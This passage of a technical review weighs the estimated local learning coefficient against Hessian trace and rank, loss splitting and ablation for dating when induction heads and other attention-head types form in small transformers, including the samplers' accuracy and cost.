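
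$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}$$

A direction with curvature far above $1/\tau r^2$ contributes almost 1/2, and a direction with curvature far below it contributes almost nothing. Take $\tau r^2 = 1$ and a network with three weights:

| Hessian eigenvalues | Estimated LLC | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.01 | 0.750 | 101.01 |
| 200, 1, 0.01 | 0.752 | 201.01 |
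| 100, 10, 0.01 | 0.955 | 110.01 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 0.995 | 102.00 |

Doubling the largest eigenvalue almost doubles the trace but hardly changes the estimate, because the data already constrained that direction. Raising the smallest from 0.01 to 1 increases the estimate by a third and the trace by 1%. So the trace mostly depends on the steepest directions, while the estimate roughly measures how many directions the data constrain. If a new circuit makes the loss depend on many weights that previously didn't affect it, the estimate should change more clearly than the trace.

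The exact λ is 1.5 in every row, half the Hessian rank, since all three eigenvalues are positive. The estimate approaches 1.5 only when $\tau r^2$ is large. For the first row it is 1.245 at $\tau r^2 = 100$ and 1.500 at a million. When $\tau r^2$ is small, the formula reduces to $\frac12\tau r^2$ times the Hessian trace. Strong localisation, which Hoogland and colleagues needed for stable estimates, makes $r$ small and so moves the estimate towards this multiple of the trace.

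Ji and colleagues measured this transition in Pythia by evaluating the formula for each attention head and MLP, using the Fisher information, which is the Hessian of the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. Up to a $\tau r^2$ of about 10, the result was proportional to the trace. At 10,000 it was a median of 28% of what proportionality would give, and at a million it was 4%. The result still grew between 10,000 and a million, roughly as $(\tau r^2)^{0.6}$, and never levelled off at a final count, because the eigenvalues had no gap separating constrained directions from free ones. For a network like this, the sampler's estimate depends heavily on a setting that the experimenter chose.

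Unlike the exact coefficient, the estimate also depends on the choice of coordinates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* presents coordinate independence as an advantage over Hessian measures, which is correct for the exact λ. The loss $(ab-1)^2$ shows how the estimate can vary. Its λ is 1/2 all along the valley, but its single nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). With $\tau r^2 = 1$, the formula gives 0.40 at the first point and 0.50 at the second, an increase of about a quarter, while the trace increases fiftyfold. With $\tau r^2 = 100$, the two estimates agree to within 0.3%.

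Lau and colleagues tested this invariance on small ReLU networks. They rescaled two adjacent layers in opposite directions by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. The plain sampler would have needed impractically small steps, so they multiplied each layer's updates by a correction computed from the rescaling factor. In a real training run nobody knows this factor, so the sampler would have to learn the correction as it runs.

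### Accuracy where the answer is known

Deep linear networks provide the main check on the estimator's accuracy. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row, with no activation functions between them. They can compute only what a single matrix could, but their loss landscape is highly degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024.

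Lau and colleagues generated random networks of this kind with up to 100 million weights and found estimates close to the formula's values at every size. The estimates stayed accurate when the researchers first trained the network and sampled around the trained weights. Aoyagi's formula is an imperfect reference, though, because it gives the smallest λ among all perfect solutions, and the solution they sampled may have had a larger one.

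*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removed this weakness by constructing solutions whose λ could be calculated exactly. It compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size for each weight (RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD), and two that use momentum. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran each sampler for 50,000 steps and kept the last 10%. For the largest networks, which had up to 100 million weights, they could test only the most degenerate solutions, because calculating λ for the others takes too much compute.

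Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. A step size that is too large for RMSProp-SGLD is also easy to notice, because the loss spikes and the estimate exceeds half the number of weights, which is impossible for a true λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated weight-refined LLCs in a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. Plain SGLD could also return a plausible but wrong number with no sign of a problem.

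In smaller networks of up to about 10,000 weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare solutions with different amounts of degeneracy. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions and too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers were consistently too high at the less degenerate solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both errors exaggerate the difference in LLC between the two kinds of solution. If the same errors occur in transformers, the rises and falls of an LLC curve would be in the right direction but look larger than they are.

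Some evidence supports the common practice of trusting the order of the estimates more than their values. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* states that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of its values for transformers, but that there is reason to trust their order. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often pairs of estimates were in the right order. In their larger networks, the adaptive samplers again did best, and they ordered pairs correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

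In deep linear networks, however, λ is always half the number of directions that lead out of the set of perfect solutions, while in general this is only an upper bound. The benchmark therefore does not test degenerate losses like $w^4$, which has λ = 1/4 instead of 1/2. The LLC should differ most from a count of directions in such cases.

Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA on a small ReLU network, using data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD was much faster, and the two methods agreed, which shows that small batches did little harm in that network. Since both methods sample from the same distribution, their agreement doesn't show that the average over this distribution equals λ.

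No theorem guarantees that the sampler will work, either. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow too quickly away from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. They say that explaining the sampler's good results on these networks is an open theoretical problem.

### Costs of the alternatives

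Estimating an LLC curve can take more computation than training the network. In one experiment, Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 images. They estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps with sampling chains of 3,000 steps on batches of 2,048. The sampling processed twelve times as many images as the training. They chose the settings with a calibration run and kept them for the whole set of experiments. Some estimates were still negative or diverged, and they removed these by hand, noting that they were too rare to change the curves.

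The weight norm takes almost no compute by comparison. It requires one pass over the saved weights, no data, and no tuning.

The Hessian trace is harder to compute. The full Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for the 3.4-million-weight language model it would fill about 45 terabytes. Hutchinson's method, published in 1990, avoids building it. One draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1 and computes $v^\top H v$. The average over many such vectors equals the trace, because the off-diagonal entries cancel. For example, if

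$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the vector (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2. Their average is 4, which is the trace. The product $Hv$ costs only a few gradient computations, since one can obtain it by differentiating the gradient along $v$.

By a rough count, estimating the Hessian trace and the learning coefficient takes similar amounts of compute. With 64 random vectors on each of 20 batches, Hutchinson's method needs 1,280 Hessian-vector products, or about 4,000 gradients if each product takes as much compute as three gradients. Twenty chains of 200 draws also need 4,000 gradients, not counting burn-in. The trace takes less compute with fewer vectors or a new batch for each vector. It is also easier to tune, because there is no step size to choose, only the number of vectors and the amount of data, and increasing either makes the result more accurate. The spread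 between vectors gives an error bar.

The Hessian trace is well defined at any checkpoint, but far from a minimum, negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones. The trace of the Fisher information avoids this problem because the Fisher information has no negative eigenvalues.

| Measure | Computation per checkpoint | What the experimenter must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | one pass over the weights | nothing |
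| Hessian trace | hundreds to thousands of Hessian–vector products | number of random vectors, amount of data |
| Estimated LLC | thousands to tens of thousands of gradients | step size, temperature, localisation, chains, draws, burn-in |
| Hessian rank | an approximate spectrum, from many Hessian–vector products | a threshold, and the precision of the spectrum |

The Hessian rank is the least convenient of these, because its value depends on the threshold. For the eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, the rank is 3 with a threshold of 0.001, 2 with 0.1 and 1 with 10. In a large network, Lanczos quadrature can estimate how many eigenvalues lie above a threshold by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by the Hessian. Ji and colleagues did this for the Fisher information of all 144 components of their Pythia model at 154 checkpoints, with 32 multiplications per random vector. The method is therefore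 feasible for a model with a billion weights, but the spectrum has no gap where the threshold would naturally go.

The estimated LLC has a similar threshold at $\gamma/n\beta$, the curvature at which a direction contributes half of its maximum. This threshold is softer, because directions near it count partially, and the experimenter sets it indirectly by choosing the localisation and the temperature. The Hessian rank's arbitrary threshold is therefore a weaker reason to prefer the estimated LLC than it first appears. The estimated LLC's remaining advantage is that it also responds to quartic and higher terms in the loss.

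*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses the full loss with less computation than SGLD. It estimates the local volume from a small number of samples, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge. The method can also measure the change in the network's predictions instead of the loss, so it works at checkpoints far from a minimum without a localising term. However, it gives the volume at one chosen tolerance, so unlike λ the result changes when one rescales the weights.

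## Can the loss curve alone show when induction heads form?

Every training run records its loss, so if the loss curve showed when induction heads form, nobody would need a sampler to date them. In some models the curve does show what Olsson and colleagues call a bump, a stretch in which the loss falls visibly faster than just before or just after.

### The bump

Olsson and colleagues compared 34 transformers, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The bump appeared alongside induction heads in models with more than one layer, with or without MLPs. It also appeared when they trained the small models only on books. The one-layer model had no bump, and the loss curves of the deeper small models first diverged from its curve during the bump.

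Induction is easier to see on the loss curve than many skills because repeated text is common and copying it helps predict many tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so learning a skill like arithmetic would barely change the curve.

Other things also bend the curve. In the small models, a scheduled cut in weight decay left a slight kink in every loss curve at step 4,750, and one six-layer model has a loss spike that Olsson and colleagues cannot explain. The learning rate was also still warming up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps the period when the small models changed, roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. The warm-up can't fully explain the bump, since the one-layer model had the same schedule but no bump. In the larger models, the timing is coarse because snapshots were taken at doubling intervals, near 2.1 and 4.3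 billion tokens for most of them, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains a single snapshot.

### Five stages of a two-layer model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first version of their paper on LLC curves, followed one small model much more closely. It is a two-layer transformer without MLPs and has about 3.4 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, at a constant learning rate, and did most of their analysis on checkpoints 100 steps apart. Plateaus in the estimated LLC divide the run into five stages:

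| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What forms, according to other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
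| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

For the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows each other token in the training text. The predictions came closest to these statistics at step 900 and then moved away from them. The model also began to depend on its positional embedding, the weights that encode each token's position in the text, at step 900. Deleting these weights did not affect the loss before then but raised it afterwards. The model then improved sharply on common three- and four-token phrases, which depend on word order.

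The induction circuit came next. Two first-layer heads began to attend more to the preceding token during LM3. During LM4, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads began to rise, and the in-context-learning score improved.

The loss curve shows little of this sequence. It has no clear plateaus, and Hoogland and colleagues write that many stages are not visible in it. Its one noticeable bump follows the fall in the LLC during LM3, so it corresponds to the boundary at step 8,500. The loss starts falling much more slowly at step 900, but most loss curves bend like this early in training, whatever the network is learning. The curve has no comparable feature at steps 6,500 or 17,000.

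The table implies that, for each doubling of the number of training steps, the loss fell by 0.43 in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4, a nearly constant rate. Over the same stages, the estimated LLC changed by +7.9, −4.1 and +8.6 per doubling. These averages over whole stages don't show the bump itself, but they show why the loss is a poor guide to where one stage ends and the next begins.

The dip in LM3 is about 3% of the rise that preceded it, and a single run can't show whether such a small change is noise. Hoogland and colleagues later trained the model from five random seeds. The first four stages, including the dip, appeared in every run, but the last stage split in two in some runs. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from such late splits because the LLC estimates are noisy by then.

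They also plot the weight norm next to the loss and the LLC, with a smoothed version of each curve and its slope. However, they don't discuss what the norm does at the stage boundaries or derive stages from it, so the plot is not a test of the norm as a detector.

### Are the stages a fair yardstick?

The stage boundaries come from the LLC curve, so the LLC finds all of them by construction. Any other measure, including the loss, the weight norm and any Hessian statistic, can at best match it.

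Hoogland and colleagues find boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and looking for steps where its slope, measured against the logarithm of the step number, is zero. The same rule would find almost nothing in the loss curve, because the loss falls almost throughout training and its slope rarely reaches zero. Someone looking for the bump in the loss curve would use a different rule, such as finding a point where the loss starts to fall faster again.

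Some boundaries of the LLC curve also meet the rule more strictly than others. At steps 6,500 and 8,500, the LLC changes direction, so its slope crosses zero. At steps 900 and 17,000, the LLC only slows down, and it rises both before and after. Hoogland and colleagues count these two as boundaries because they treat any slope below some tolerance as flat, and a different tolerance could remove them or add others.

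The fair test is whether the boundaries match changes in measures that do not depend on the LLC:

| Boundary | LLC curve | Independent markers | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Rise slows | Bigram match is closest; positional embedding becomes useful | Bends, as most do |
| 6,500 | Starts to fall | Previous-token scores begin to rise in the next 2,000 steps | No clear feature |
| 8,500 | Starts to rise | Prefix-matching scores begin to rise, in-context learning follows | Bump |
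| 17,000 | Rise slows | No new structure found afterwards | No clear feature |

By this standard, the LLC does better than the loss. Its two changes of direction bracket the period when the previous-token heads start to form. The loss curve does not show this period. The LLC also turns downward before the loss bump, so on this run it is an earlier signal.

The match is less exact than the table suggests. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes within each stage after using the LLC to divide training into stages, so they may have missed changes at other times. This is a concern for the bigram and phrase measures, but less of one for the three induction markers, which Olsson and colleagues had established two years earlier. Even the induction markers are matched to stages and not exact steps, so a score that "begins to increase" in LM4 could do so at any point in 8,500 steps. Hoogland and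 colleagues also describe the stage boundaries as points where structures finish forming, but they mostly report when the marker scores begin to change.

When the circuit appears to form also depends on the measure used. K-composition, computed from the weights alone, measures how strongly a second-layer head's keys read what a first-layer head writes. The two future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. If the circuit starts to form then, the nearest LLC boundary is at step 900, and the dip in LM3 comes well after the start.

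A one-layer model serves as a control because induction heads can't form in it. Hoogland and colleagues trained one on the same kind of data, and at step 900 it went through the same change from bigrams to longer phrases. Its LLC estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900, and a bump in the loss followed, much as in the two-layer model's LM3. They did not investigate the reason. Neither an LLC dip nor a loss bump is therefore specific to induction heads. Both may indicate that the model is about to start using a new kind of information, which in the one-layer model was probably position. The result also weakens the simple reading that the bump marks the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues' own one-layer model supports.

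### What networks learn while the loss is flat

A circuit can form while the loss curve is flat. In grokked modular addition, for example, the training and test losses both stay flat while the Fourier circuit grows. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied the same problem in small transformers that see new data at every step, so memorising a training set plays no part.

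The main task is a moving sum. The network reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, an input that begins 3, 5, 14 should give an output that begins 3, 8, 2. A one-layer transformer with a single attention head can solve the task perfectly, but its loss stays nearly flat for a while and then drops suddenly. During the plateau, the network already gets the first output right, since that only requires copying.

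Since the correct solution is known, Gopalani and Hu could measure how much of the head's total attention falls on the positions it needs. This fraction rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, with much of the rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely changing. Like the prefix-matching score, it is an independent marker, and it changes before the loss does.

They then intervened during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network converge sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. Giving the network a finished attention pattern and retraining the rest almost removed the plateau, but giving it a finished MLP or finished embeddings did not. These interventions show, more strongly than a coincidence in time could, that the loss stays flat in this task because the attention pattern forms slowly.

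Two other signals changed during the plateau, and measuring them required no knowledge of the solution. The network began by repeating the same token, with about 80% of outputs equal to their neighbour after 50 steps, and its internal activations at different positions became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both signals fell back before the loss dropped. Computing them takes only a few forward passes, which makes them attractive alternatives to the LLC as early warnings, although Gopalani and Hu did not estimate the LLC for comparison. However, on a task in which the correct output never contains two equal neighbours, the network did not repeat neighbouring tokens, so detecting repetition required a different measure. Activations at different positions were also similar in early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open language models. In the 7-billion-parameter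 OLMo 2, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This drop can be used to date a general change early in training, but not to identify a circuit.

### Splitting the loss

The loss curve misses events partly because it is an average. Researchers can keep the same cheap measurement and divide it up.

The in-context-learning score already splits the loss by position, since it compares a late token with an early one. Olsson and colleagues also computed how the loss changes with position at every snapshot. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token, but afterwards it kept falling beyond that point. This split requires no sampler, and its result is much clearer than the bump in the loss curve. But it detects the circuit's effect on predictions, so it can't be expected to show the previous-token heads before they help the model predict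 anything.

Splitting the loss by token gives more detail. Olsson and colleagues followed individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The last piece of "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage, became much easier to predict during the transition. The first "Potter" after "Mrs" became harder to predict, because the earlier text had always followed "Mrs" with "Dursley" and the model now copied that pattern. These changes partly cancel in the total loss. Someone who already knows what induction does can also track the loss only on tokens that copying could predict.

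One can also use the individual losses without choosing a subset. Olsson and colleagues took the losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which they varied most. Each model's path through this plane turned abruptly during the transition, except the one-layer model's. Hoogland and colleagues did a similar analysis of their two-layer model's outputs and found two turning points, at steps 7,000 and 17,700. These are close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, and the second involves repeated patterns of the kind that induction heads complete. This method, which needs no sampler, therefore found two of the four boundaries, but not the one at 8,500, where the prefix-matching scores begin to rise. A turn by itself is weak evidence, because the same analysis of a random walk also produces smooth curves with turns.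 Hoogland and colleagues therefore required the turn to appear in all three pairings of the top three directions.

Token-level loss curves suggest that sudden changes are common in ordinary training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the losses of a million tokens in context during language-model training and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. The paper displays five high-signal examples from each tenth of the run, in which the loss falls from high to low over a limited period. These examples show that abrupt token-level learning happens throughout training, but not that every token is learned this way.

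A change in the loss curve is easier to find than its cause. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers and grouped output tokens whose losses fell at similar times. The groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer, but they did not isolate carrying a 1 to the next column. Even in the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When a token requires both carrying and the skill specific to its digit position, its single loss curve mixes the effects of learning each.

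Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the skills by also splitting the loss by direction in weight space. At each step, they attributed part of a token's change in loss to the weights' movement along each of up to 50 directions, then grouped the tokens separately for each direction. The best group was now 97% carries. About 36% of the groups showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, but none of the groups based on the ordinary loss did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the same method identified grammatical constructions.

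This extra detail gives up much of the loss curve's advantage in compute, because the directions are the steepest ones of the Hessian at successive checkpoints. The method also needs frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps in the addition experiment, and Kangaslahti and colleagues used it only on small models. For induction heads, splitting the loss by position takes far less compute, and it works because researchers already know that copying helps most late in a text.

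## Do Hessian measures find the induction circuit and the heads that carry it?

The most direct comparison between the LLC and the Hessian measures is in the appendices of *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, by George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues. They tracked the Hessian trace, the Fisher trace and the Hessian rank in the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into five stages. They also tracked how much the loss rises when a head's output is removed or replaced (ablation). The LLC defines the stage boundaries, so the other measures can at best match it at finding them. The attention heads are a fairer test, because the prefix-matching score identifies the induction heads without using the LLC.

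### The whole network

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace by Hutchinson's method, with 100 text samples and 50 random vectors. Using fewer samples and vectors made the curve noisier but otherwise changed it little.

| Stage boundary (step) | LLC | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Rise slows | Marks the boundary |
| 6,500 | Starts to fall | No visible change |
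| 8,500 | Starts to rise | Marks the boundary |
| 17,000 | Mostly stops rising | Keeps rising |

The trace misses one boundary, at step 6,500, just before the previous-token heads start to form. This favours the LLC, but the LLC falls by only about 3% there. Wang and colleagues plot the trace on a logarithmic axis that covers at least a hundredfold range, so a 3% fall would take up less than 1% of the height and be too small to see.

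The LLC's dip also depends on the training seed and on how the LLC is estimated. When Wang and colleagues trained the model from three more random seeds, the whole-network LLC never fell in some of the runs, although Hoogland and colleagues saw the dip in all five of theirs. In the original run, the dip flattened out or moved earlier when Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC on other kinds of text. They attribute this more to a small increase in the sampler setting $n\beta$, from 23 to 30, than to the text.

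After step 17,000, the trace kept rising while the LLC stayed nearly level. This can happen if the loss gets steeper along directions that the data already constrain. But the network was also still reorganising. One first-layer head, which attends almost entirely to the current token, became much more strongly connected to several second-layer heads towards the end of the fourth stage, and these connections weakened just as sharply early in the fifth. The trace may therefore have kept rising because of real changes that barely affected the LLC. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

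The Fisher trace has roughly the same shape as the Hessian trace but is noisier. The Fisher information equals the Hessian of the loss on text the model generates, so Wang and colleagues had the model write new text at every checkpoint and applied Hutchinson's method. They attribute the noise to the changing text. But they also used only 30 samples and 5 random vectors, about a thirtieth of the computation they spent on the Hessian trace, so the comparison does not show that the Fisher trace is inherently noisier. They computed it only for the whole network and did not pursue it further.

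### Why the Hessian rank was inconclusive

Wang and colleagues estimated the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold $\tau$ without computing them all. They used a polynomial $p$ that is close to 0 below $\tau$ and close to 1 above it. Each eigenvalue $\mu$ of the Hessian $H$ becomes an eigenvalue $p(\mu)$ of $p(H)$, so the trace of $p(H)$ is roughly the number of eigenvalues above $\tau$. Hutchinson's method can estimate this trace.

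Choosing $\tau$ is difficult because the spectrum often had no clear gap and its scale changed greatly during training, with the largest eigenvalue reaching about 5,000. Wang and colleagues tried two rules. The fixed rule set $\tau$ to 500 at every checkpoint, which is far too high for the early ones, where the eigenvalues are smaller. The adaptive rule set $\tau$ to 7% of the current largest eigenvalue, so the count of eigenvalues above $\tau$ can change just because the threshold moved. For example, if the eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 1, the threshold is 7 and the count is 2. If the largest eigenvalue doubles to 200, the threshold becomes 14 and the count falls to 1, although no direction has become flatter.

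The fixed rule gave counts between about 8,310 and 8,350 over the whole run, and the adaptive rule gave counts between about 21,700 and 22,050, so neither curve changes by more than about 2%. The fixed-rule counts are almost certainly far too high. If 8,310 directions had curvature above 500, they would contribute more than 4 million to the trace. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues to cancel positive ones, yet its trace reaches only about 50,000, enough for about 100 such directions. A likely cause is that a polynomial cannot be exactly 0 below the threshold. If it is off by a quarter of a percent, 3.4 million nearly flat directions add about 8,500 to the count, which would also explain why the curve hardly moves.

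Wang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They distrust the rank estimate partly because it did not show the stage boundaries that other measures find. This criterion makes the rank hard to test fairly, since a correct rank curve without those boundaries would also have looked like a faulty estimate. They suggest repeating the test on a network small enough for every eigenvalue to be computed exactly.

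### The LLC of a single head

Each layer of the model has eight attention heads. The label 1:6 means head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero. The induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7, the last two heads of the second layer. In the first layer, 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, and 0:5 attends to the current token. Wang and colleagues call the other eleven heads multigram heads, because removing them mostly hurts the prediction of common phrases. A multigram is a frequent sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

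To define an LLC for one head, one freezes all the other weights at their trained values. Let $V$ be the head's weights and $q'$ a set of texts, and let $\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings of $V$ whose loss on $q'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's. Then

$$\lambda(w^*;V,q') = -\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)}$$

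If $q'$ is the training data, this is the weight-refined LLC. If $V$ is the whole network and $q'$ is some other kind of text, it is the data-refined LLC. One can also restrict both the weights and the data, for example to measure one head on computer code. The sampler then moves only the weights in $V$ and computes the loss on $q'$.

The heads' weight-refined LLC curves start out alike and diverge during training. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by similarity with four standard clustering algorithms, using no information about what the heads do. With the second layer split into two groups, three of the algorithms put the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, in one group and the six multigram heads in the other. The fourth put two bracket-matching heads, 1:3 and 1:5, with the induction heads and separated the two pairs only when set to three groups. There are 28 ways to choose two heads out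 of eight, so this match is unlikely to be luck.

In the first layer, all four algorithms separated the previous-token and current-token heads from the multigram heads when set to produce two groups. With three groups, two of the algorithms also separated the current-token head, 0:5, from the two previous-token heads, which matches the functional types exactly. The other two divided the multigram heads instead.

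At the end of training, the multigram heads that had memorised more phrases tended to have a higher weight-refined LLC than others in the same layer. The squared correlation was 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second, based on only five and six heads. The induction heads ended with a low LLC, which fits the idea that a simple rule takes less information to specify than a list of phrases. A head can also have a low value because another head acts as its backup. But two of the three extra runs produced only one induction head, and its curve was still distinct from those of the other heads, so the separation does not depend on having a backup.

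### The same heads under the trace and ablation

Wang and colleagues also computed the Hessian trace for each head by differentiating the loss only with respect to that head's weights. They ablated each head in three ways, replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on a different text.

| Heads | Weight-refined LLC | Per-head Hessian trace | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:7, induction | Groups with 1:6 | Stands out by a later peak | Stands out, with a rise between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
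| 1:6, induction | Groups with 1:7 | Could pass for a multigram head | Less distinct, though its curve has a different shape |
| 0:1 and 0:4, previous-token | Group together | Noisy plateaus that last until the heads connect most strongly to the induction heads | Rise between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
| 0:5, current-token | Groups with 0:1 and 0:4 or separates, depending on the number of groups | Stands out by its size | Stands out by a rise and fall |
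| 0:0, multigram | Similar to other first-layer multigram heads, but higher | No separate signal reported | Stands out for most of training |

The Hessian trace does fairly well in the first layer. The traces for the multigram heads there peak together around the end of the second or third stage, close to a turning point in how strongly these heads connect to second-layer heads. The plateaus in the traces for the previous-token heads also end at about the right time. These comparisons use composition scores, which come from the weights alone and so are independent of the LLC.

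The main failure is head 1:6. Its Hessian trace has two peaks, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the second was a real event, the end of a plateau that began at the first, or noise. This makes the trace less useful for dating circuit formation, because someone who did not already know about the induction heads would have no reason to prefer any of these readings. The weight-refined LLC has clearer peaks.

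Ablation also shows 1:7 more clearly than 1:6. The two heads do similar work and 1:7 forms first, so the network may lose little when 1:6 is missing, the kind of compensation that Singh and colleagues saw. Ablation does single out 0:0, which behaved differently from the other multigram heads early on. At step 8,500, it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, but by the end it was an ordinary multigram head. The only sign of this difference in the LLC curve of 0:0 is that the curve is higher. Ablation also takes less compute than the LLC and needs no sampler, though the experimenter must choose what to put in place of the head's output.

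At the end of training, the head ranking from swapping in outputs from other texts is very close to the LLC ranking, and both resemble the ranking by Hessian trace. The LLC's advantage therefore lies mostly in the shape of its curves during training.

The sampler settings may partly explain the similar ranking. Wang and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and a localisation strength of 200. If the loss around a head is roughly quadratic, a direction with curvature of about 6.7 contributes half of its maximum to the estimated LLC. If all of a head's curvature lay in much flatter directions, its estimated LLC would be about 0.075 times its Hessian trace. Steeper directions add less than 0.075 times their curvature, so the two measures can still differ.

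### What the heads do on code

The LLC's strongest result on single heads came from restricting the data. Code often repeats names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary training text, and the heads that had memorised non-code phrases to have a lower one. Both predictions held. By the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same weight-refined LLC on the training text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher one on code. Wang and colleagues then ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters.

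The LLC on code also peaked at different times for the two induction heads, several thousand steps earlier for 1:7 than for 1:6. To check whether these peaks show when each head formed, Wang and colleagues ablated one head at a time and measured the in-context-learning score. With 1:7 removed, the score improved at about the time when the LLC of 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 removed, it improved when the LLC of 1:7 peaked. This is better evidence than a match with the stage boundaries, because the score is measured independently of the LLC. However, the LLC did not give an early warning. When Wang and colleagues let the weights of both heads vary together, the turning point in the LLC coincided with the end of the improvement in the score.

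The Hessian trace gave no comparable result. Its per-head curves on code were much noisier, did not respond to most stage boundaries and seemed to give no information beyond the curves from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call this inconclusive because some earlier runs were less noisy despite using less compute, which suggests a problem with the method.

Some of these traces were also negative, which cannot happen at a minimum of the loss. The model was training on a broad mix of text, so there is no reason to expect its weights to be at a minimum of the loss on code alone. The LLC estimator also assumes a minimum, and in one of the extra runs some of its per-head estimates on code were negative.

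### How far to trust the comparison

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* states in the introduction to its appendices that the LLC "consistently outperforms" the Hessian measures, but the comparison itself supports a weaker claim. Wang and colleagues write in their discussion of the trace that the LLC "appears to present a clearer picture" for the model they studied, and they say there is only tentative evidence that it provides information beyond the trace.

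Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the LLC curves but judged the trace curves by eye. For each head, they also joined the LLC curve on code to the one on ordinary text before clustering, and the induction heads differ most from the rest on code. From the trace curves, they found that head 1:6 "could" belong with the multigram heads. That finding might not hold if the trace curves were clustered the same way, which would have been a simple and much fairer test.

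They also chose the number of groups by looking at the results, because the usual statistics for judging clusters worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. They did not quantify how closely a peak in either the LLC or the trace matches the rise of the prefix-matching score, so "clearer" is a visual judgement.

The team also had a stake in the outcome. Three of the five, including Zach Furman, who ran the Hessian experiments, had helped write the paper that introduced the LLC. The group had developed a procedure for calibrating the LLC's settings but had far less experience with the Hessian rank. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the appendices openly report the LLC's weaknesses, including its sensitivity to tuning. But a team that worked mainly on Hessian methods might have found better settings for the rank and a better way to smooth the trace.

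Wang and colleagues reply to part of this concern. The trace uses second derivatives at a single setting of the weights, whereas the LLC estimator uses gradients at many nearby settings. An error in one calculation is therefore unlikely to appear in the other, so they argue that agreement between the two is informative. This is a good argument that the LLC's stages don't come from a faulty sampler, and it makes the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500, which both measures show, more credible.

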